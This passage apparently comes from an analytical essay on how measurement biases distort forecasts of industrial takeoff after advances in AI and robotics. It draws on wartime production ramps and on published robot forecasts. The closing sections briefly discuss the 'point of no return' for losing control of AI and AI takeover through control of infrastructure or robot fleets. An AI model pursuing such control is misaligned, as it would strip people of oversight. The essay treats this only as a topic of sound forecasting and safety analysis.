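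Growth rates alone would not show why Mesquite failed. The Army spent $469 million on a plant that had produced no usable shell bodies two years after it opened. Officials had accepted an unproven process, a choice they called "high-risk, high-reward," because it adapted machines that were already available and seemed likely to save time. The Army now plans to make 20,000 bodies a month there and get another 9,000 a month from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028. If that works, production will have doubled about every 29 months on the way to 100,000, instead of every 15 or 16 months as planned.

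European governments also promised more than they could deliver on time. The EU set a goal of a million shells for Ukraine by March 2024, although its industry could make only 300,000 to 400,000 a year when the war began. Gosselin-Malo (2023) reported in *Facing failure, Estonia pushes EU ammunition target for Ukraine* that the goal was already close to failure by November 2023. In July 2026 NATO announced plans for four million shells a year, according to Абрамович in *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік*. Dividing that figure by the EU's early capacity would give a large but misleading multiplier, because it would compare a plan with actual capacity, and NATO with the EU.

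### Preparation before the counted start

Much of the work behind the American aircraft ramp, as with the German fighters of 1944, took place before the usual count begins. Manufacturers were expanding well before their own government placed large orders. In 1938, Hacker writes, allied governments bought five times as many American aircraft as the United States did. Britain and France also paid for new engine factories. The companies still needed around two years to fill the allied orders, and had delivered only a fraction when Germany invaded France in May 1940.

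Time reported in the autumn of 1940 that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney had raised its capacity nearly tenfold since January 1939. A researcher who starts counting in 1941 leaves out that increase. Preparing to expand can even reduce output for a while, and a growth rate measured from that low point is too high. Exports of planes to Britain and Canada fell from 365 in August 1940 to 204 in September, and William Knudsen, who was advising Roosevelt on production, explained that companies were temporarily neglecting current output to expand their factories.

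The Army had prepared too. Its officers surveyed firms' factories during the 1920s and 1930s, and the surveyed firms later received over 90% of its weapons and ammunition contracts. In the late 1930s it placed small trial orders so that companies could learn to make unfamiliar equipment. Winchester estimated that such an order saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle. When the United States entered the war, the War Department had completed 57% of its new plant construction.

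American munitions production reached its peak in late 1943, usually dated to November. The length of the ramp depends on when the clock starts.

| Starting point | Time to November 1943 |
|---|---|
| Munich agreement, September 1938 | 62 months |
| Army's munitions programme, June 1940 | 41 months |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 23 months |

Prewar planners expected the process to take 18 months. The actual time was close to that only when counted from Pearl Harbor, and that count leaves out the construction of most of the plants.

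Suppose a factory owner spends two years building and tooling a plant, then quadruples output in the third year. Output doubles every six months measured from the start of the rise, but every 18 months measured from the decision to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months. A forecaster who assumes a sudden breakthrough in robotics should use the rate measured from the decision. The faster rate applies only if companies have already built the factories in anticipation.

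### Building a fair sample

A fair sample starts with a list written before the results were known, and the American armed forces left a good one. According to Hacker, planners between the wars classified about 1,200 items as their highest priority because they were complicated, slow to make or needed in large quantities. The government later published monthly production figures for July 1940 to August 1945. A historian could draw 50 of the 1,200 items at random and look up what happened to each.

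For every item, the researcher would record the date of the decision to expand, output on that date, the target and its deadline. They would then record output at fixed intervals, such as one, two and three years after the decision, and on the deadline, so that no one can choose a flattering window later. Programmes that the government cancelled stay in the sample, with a note on whether they were failing or no longer needed. If a programme produced nothing, its multiplier is zero and has no logarithm, so the researcher should report the median and the spread instead of a geometric mean.

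Even a fair sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the multipliers varied as much as in the invented example, a sample of 50 would put the typical doubling time between 15 and 31 months, and a sample of 20 would put it between 13 and 45 months. Six cases can support only a very rough estimate, however carefully the researcher chooses them.

Roosevelt's speech of January 1942 gives a smaller list of targets, covering planes, tanks, anti-aircraft guns and merchant ships in each of two years. All eight belong in the sample, whether or not the programmes became famous.

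Modern lists of targets are harder to find. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). A researcher would have to collect targets contract by contract, including little-noticed failures. For example, the contractor for a new American tank shell had delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*).

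Collecting failures from audits and news reports would create the opposite bias, because inspectors and journalists look for trouble. The 1917 aircraft, the Mesquite plant and the tank shell are no more typical than the Liberty ship or the B-24, and averaging only these failures would make takeoff look too slow.

### Satisfied demand and good management

A fair sample can also underestimate how fast factories could raise output. Many ramps slowed because buyers had enough, not because producers had reached a limit. For American munitions, extending the 1940–43 window to 1944 lengthens the doubling time from under eight months to 10 months. If that slowdown came from falling demand, the shorter figure is the better guide to a robot build-out, since the first few million robots would hardly satisfy demand.

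But demand does not explain the whole slowdown. *Combat Planes*, published in the Otago Daily Times in August 1943, reported an estimate that aircraft plants needed 58,000 more workers every month for a year to reach a planned peak of 10,000 planes a month in 1944. Production in 1944 averaged about 8,000 a month. Hacker also describes manpower shortages that lasted until the end of the war, and rising demand for some naval shells in 1944 and 1945. An estimator should therefore check each product for unfilled orders. The slow years belong in the average if customers were still waiting, but not if the government was cancelling orders or leaving plants idle.

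Forecasters have another reason to favour the fastest cases, which is that management could improve. Better decisions might have avoided the problems at Mesquite and the late start on synthetic rubber. If AI systems could run every factory as well as the best human managers, forecasts based on typical past results would be too pessimistic. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers throughout, so their estimates don't account for this improvement.

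The size of this effect depends on why some programmes grew faster than others. In the invented example, if AI ran every programme as well as the best-managed quarter of them, and management explained all the differences in growth, the typical multiplier would rise from 1.5x to 2.4x and the doubling time would fall from about 20 months to 9. If management explained half the variance, the multiplier would be 2.1x and the doubling time 11 months. If the fast programmes were just easier or luckier, better management would change neither figure.

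The historical record suggests that management mattered a great deal but was not the only factor. American builders finished a shell-loading plant in nine months on average, while no British ordnance plant had taken less than a year. But Hacker also finds that officials were soon limited by how quickly people could move tools, build plants and train staff. A forecaster who expects AI managers to be excellent can reasonably give more weight to well-run programmes. However, the forecaster should identify those programmes by the decisions made at the time, since a fast result may owe as much to an easy product or a low base.

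## Correcting an AI takeoff estimate for measurement bias

Three published forecasts describe how fast production could grow after a breakthrough in AI or robotics. Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, and conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), estimates that converted car plants could reach a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in a Forethought note, forecast that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, after which the number of robots would double about once a year.

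| | Denain and Rivière | Todd | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they count | Humanoids made per year | Robots made per year, estimated from the weight of cars | Physical output, then the stock of robots |
| Base | 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 | 10,000 a year | Today's output and factories |
| Cases and evidence | Six demand shocks, factory building times, supplies of parts | Car makers in the Second World War, Tesla | The best workers and firms, US manufacturing accounts |
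| Path to a whole-economy rate | None | None | Direct for physical output, but not for robots |
| Implied doubling time | 9 months for 3 million, 6 months for 10 million | Under 4 months | 11 to 18 months, then about 12 |

In the last column, "a few years" means three to five. Two of the forecasts cover only robots, so calculating the economy's growth rate from them requires working out the robots' share of the economy.

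### Ten million humanoids as a share of manufacturing

Suppose the world makes 3 million humanoids a year, or 10 million, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. This calculation uses a price of $30,000 per robot. Binder puts Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and Tesla's reported target for its full-sized Optimus at $20,000, while Todd puts today's humanoids at about $100,000.

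The next step is to convert sales to value added. Suppose robot makers add a third of the price, other manufacturers add another third by supplying gears, motors and steel, and mines, power companies and service firms add the rest.

The UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure* puts world manufacturing value added at $1,956 per person in 2025, at 2020 prices. For 8.2 billion people, that is $16.0 trillion. Macrotrends' *World Manufacturing Output* gives $16.6 trillion for 2024 in current dollars, so choosing between 2020 prices and current dollars hardly affects the result.

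| | 3 million a year | 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at $30,000 each | $90bn | $300bn |
| Value added by robot makers | $30bn | $100bn |
| Value added by robot makers and the manufacturers that supply them | $60bn | $200bn |
| Share of world manufacturing value added | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The last row uses the third, because gear and motor makers are part of manufacturing too. Ten million humanoids would account for 0.6% of manufacturing at $13,500 each and about 4% at $100,000 each.

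Increasing humanoid production from 200,000 a year to 3 million in three years would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of world manufacturing. Increasing it to 10 million would add 0.4 points. The UN Statistics Division puts manufacturing growth in 2025 at 2.7%, a rate at which output doubles in 26 years. The humanoids would shorten that to 25 years in the first case, with their own production doubling every nine months, and to 23 years in the second, with it doubling every six.

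These figures assume that companies build new factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them, so the build-out would take few workers from other industries.

Converting car plants would displace much more. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. Making ten million humanoids would therefore displace about 11 million cars. If humanoids and cars both sell for $30,000, total sales would fall slightly.

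A count of robots also leaves out factory construction. If each of the 20 plants cost $5 billion (an invented figure) and took two years to build, companies would spend $50 billion a year building them. Robot sales, at the starting rate of 200,000 a year, would be only $6 billion a year. In the first year after the surge in demand, the robot count would therefore miss most of the extra economic activity.

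### The work that robots do after delivery

A robot's price can be small compared with its economic effect, because a robot provides services every year. Forethought starts from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night covers three shifts, and under AI direction it might be twice as productive as the average worker. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year.

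A $30,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year produces eight times its price annually. Ten million such robots would do $2.4 trillion of work a year, about 2% of a $120 trillion world economy and 12 times the value that manufacturers added by making them. Valuing robots only by their price would therefore greatly understate their effect.

But $2.4 trillion is a generous estimate. If each robot did the job of only one worker, the total would be $400 billion, and wages in most countries are well below American ones. The gain also depends on whether the workers replaced by robots find other jobs. If a replaced warehouse worker doesn't, the warehouse handles as many boxes as before and output doesn't rise. And once robots are plentiful, manual work will be cheaper, so valuing it at today's wages exaggerates growth, just as valuing future robots at today's prices does.

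*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) compares robots with people by useful work as well as by number. Robots overtake people in useful work when their number multiplied by the yearly output of each exceeds the same product for human workers. If one robot does the work of six people, as in Forethought's example, 600 million robots would match a world labour force of 3.6 billion. For robots to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5% a year from the 2025 stock, doubling every 15 months. A forecaster who waited until robots outnumbered people would recognise their economic importance much too late.

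Todd assumes that a robot lasts three years. Steady production of 10 million a year would then maintain a stock of 30 million robots, equal to 180 million workers, or 5% of the labour force. At a billion a year, the stock would pass 600 million robots, equal to the whole labour force, within the first year.

### A billion robots from car plants

Todd derives the figure of a billion robots a year from the weight of cars produced. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car plants produced half as much weight as before, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

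To go from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years, production would have to grow 10x a year, and none of Denain and Rivière's six historical cases exceeded 4.7x. Todd acknowledges that it could take much longer. If companies could not use car plants and production doubled every year, reaching a billion would take 17 years. Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past.

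Denain and Rivière's floor-space estimates imply that the factories that make 90 million cars could make about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of the figure based on weight. A robot is light but has many motors and joints, so a kilogram of robot probably takes more work than a kilogram of car. The floor-space figure could be too low, though, because it rests on one early factory's production target, which Denain and Rivière reduced by 40%.

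The supply of parts also suggests that a billion is too high. Building that many robots a year would take about 2,000 times the current output of reducers, and Denain and Rivière consider only a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible by 2030 after a surge in demand. A reader who replied to Todd compared humanoids with surgical robots and chip-making equipment instead of cars, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. A billion robots a year within five years is therefore better treated as an upper limit than a central forecast.

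The economic value of a billion robots depends heavily on which year's prices the estimator uses. At today's $100,000 each, they would be worth $100 trillion, nearly as much as everything the world now produces in a year. But Todd expects costs to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, which would reduce the price to about $2,500 each and the total to $2.5 trillion. The 90 million cars that the converted car plants no longer made would have been worth $2.25 trillion, assuming $25,000 each. At the later robot prices, converting every car plant in the world would barely change the value of what those plants make, although the robots could transform the supply of labour.

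### A tenfold rise in physical output

Forethought gets its tenfold rise by multiplying three gains. AI systems that watch and advise workers could make the average worker about twice as productive. Better planning could make the average firm three times as productive. Office workers who moved to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Each of these gains can happen only once, like the wartime return of the unemployed to work.

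The estimates of the first two gains are also based on the best performers. In the studies Forethought cites, workers three standard deviations above average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average output, and firms two standard deviations above average produce 1.7 to 3.7 times. Using top performers is reasonable because the claim is that AI could bring everyone up to their level. But some of the best firms' lead comes from better equipment, which, as Forethought notes, AI could not quickly spread to other firms.

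Multiplying the gains also assumes that there are enough machines. Suppose twice as many workers are each twice as productive, so effective labour rises fourfold while the number of machines stays the same. With Field's weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, output rises 2.6-fold. Better management would raise that to 7.9-fold if it tripled output, or to 4.5-fold if it multiplied output by only 1.7.

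The estimate's timing is harder to defend than its size. American GNP rose at most 1.64-fold between 1940 and 1943, during an emergency and with a large reserve of idle workers. Higher output per hour contributed little. AI might manage people much better than wartime officials did, but workers would still have to learn new jobs, and firms would have to reorganise while continuing to produce.

A tenfold rise in physical output also raises GDP by less than tenfold. According to the UN Statistics Division, manufacturing makes up 15.6% of world GDP. If manufacturing rose tenfold and everything else stayed the same, GDP would rise 2.4-fold at the starting prices. If that took three to five years, GDP would double every 2.4 to 4 years. If manufactured goods also became 90% cheaper relative to everything else, GDP would rise by only 16% at the final prices. Including construction, mining and farming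 in physical output would make the rise in GDP larger.

For the later stage, when robots build robots, Forethought divides the value that American manufacturers add in a year by the value of their plant and equipment. The result is 0.48, which Forethought takes to mean a doubling time of about two years. With compounding, the doubling time is 17 months, or 21 months if 8% of machines wear out each year. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation and AI management to shorten the doubling time to a year or less, which is close to Binder's result from far more detailed tables.

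Forethought also considers how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but including the cost of rapidly building new factories raises the doubling time to one to two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes growth paid for by the robots' own earnings as a soft lower bound, because other investors could contribute. Outside money would speed up growth only while factories and parts were available.

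Forethought's historical evidence is weaker. Its examples are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which all doubled about every two years. These are successful products, and each could draw parts and workers from a much larger economy. Forethought's appendix ends with a more cautious estimate than its summary, putting the first robot doublings "on the order of a few years".

Even if automated factories doubled their output every year, their small starting share would delay the effect on the physical economy. If they began with 1% of physical output and everything else grew by 3% a year, total physical output would take a little over six years to double.

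### Direction and rough size of the biases

The error sizes in this table come from the wartime series and worked examples, and may differ in other cases.

| Error | Effect on the takeoff estimate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from an unusually low base | Too fast | Doubling time halved (machine tools: 6 months instead of 13) |
| Counting shipments as value added | Too fast | Contribution to growth 1.5 to 3 times too large |
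| Ignoring displaced output | Too fast | Doubling time up to six times too short (aircraft: 10 months; aircraft and cars together: 5 years) |
| Extending growth that came from slack | Too fast | Output about twice too high after ten years |
| Averaging only successes | Too fast | Doubling time halved |
| Missing quality gains in unit counts | Too slow for bombers, but unit counts are too fast for cheap drones | Aircraft doubling time about a fifth too long |
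| Leaving out factory building | Too slow | Can be several times robot sales in the first year |
| Including years when demand was satisfied | Too slow | Doubling time up to 30% too long (US munitions) |
| Assuming a fixed human workforce | Too slow after full automation, about right before it | Four years or more instead of one to three |
| Choosing one year's prices | Too fast with early prices if robots become cheaper, too slow with late ones | A billion robots: $100 trillion or $2.5 trillion |
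| Valuing robots by price instead of work | Too slow for the supply of labour, about right for factory output | 2 to 12 times |

An estimator can't just multiply these corrections together, because several of them overlap. A product that started from a tiny base is also more likely to appear on a list of fast successes, so correcting fully for both would remove part of its growth twice. The corrections for slack and displacement can't both apply to the same worker, since a factory that hires an unemployed worker takes nobody from another employer.

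*When will androids outnumber humans?* separates growth due to a larger market from growth due to robots building robots, so that a model does not count the same feedback twice. A forecaster who extends a trend in robot sales and then adds extra growth for self-replication has to check that the trend does not already include growth from robots building robots.

For the first three years after a surge in demand, the most important corrections are weighting robots by their small share of the economy and subtracting displaced output, which make the estimated takeoff slower. Ten years later, the larger error could be assuming a fixed workforce, and correcting it would make the estimated takeoff faster.

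### Defining takeoff by world output

Whether a corrected estimate counts as a fast takeoff depends on the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories don't specify what has to happen for a takeoff to be complete.

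Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The United States came close to that between 1940 and 1943, when official figures imply a doubling time of 4.2 years, but it was a single country and kept up the pace for only three years.

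*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could fail this test, because AI might add little to the economy until shortly before it dominates. A reply, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple example in which AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, and AI output either triples or quadruples every year.

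| Year | AI output, tripling | Total | AI output, quadrupling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 3.1 | 103 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 12.5 | 113 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles over four years and then doubles in one. A little growth in human output would complete the four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year, total output rises only 1.5-fold in the four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as fast. A fairly small error in the estimate of AI's growth rate can therefore change whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast.

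The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40 to 50%, up from 30% earlier, with most of that probability close to the boundary. Growth would be slower if people and AI systems made each other more productive, or if capital accumulated slowly. It would be faster if much of AI's work went into improving AI. According to the reply, takeoff could also be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how one values AI research.

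Regulation could also keep GDP growth slow even if AI tools became very powerful. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* points out that governments might keep AI from changing housing or medicine.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects more broadly that what matters most for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before growth speeds up, because transforming the world economy takes factories, new products and AI cheap enough to replace millions of workers. Gaining control of a government might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

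Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come after the acceleration.

Christiano's test has the advantage of using world output, which statisticians already measure, although the wartime estimates of American GNP show how much they can disagree about it. Kokotajlo replies that precision is of little use if the measure misses what people care about, and agrees that the stock market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than GDP. That seems right for forecasting loss of control, but Christiano's test is more useful for forecasting industrial growth, provided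 the forecaster states which prices and industries it includes.

### Measures for power, living standards and control

The best measures of military power are the weapons a country makes, valued at the same prices for all countries, and the industries that could make more of them. Goldsmith's wartime comparison of munitions output used the first measure. GDP includes many services that contribute little to a war, and a count of weapons ignores their size and cost. A country's output relative to its rivals matters more than its total output. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

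Living standards depend on what households consume, including services, at the prices they pay. Industrial output can be a poor guide to living standards for years. Higgs estimates that American consumption per person fell while munitions output soared. An AI build-out could begin similarly, since Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery and construction workers.

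To assess the risk of losing control of AI, Kokotajlo would look at conditions before the point of no return, including whether smaller AI failures have given people a chance to learn, how widely people recognise the danger, how much the leading AI systems differ, and whether one project or many lead the field. Physical production still matters because, as Forethought notes, many routes to an AI takeover depend on controlling new infrastructure. But 10 million robots that take instructions from a single AI system would pose a different danger from 10 million under thousands of separate owners, even though both would add the same amount to GDP.
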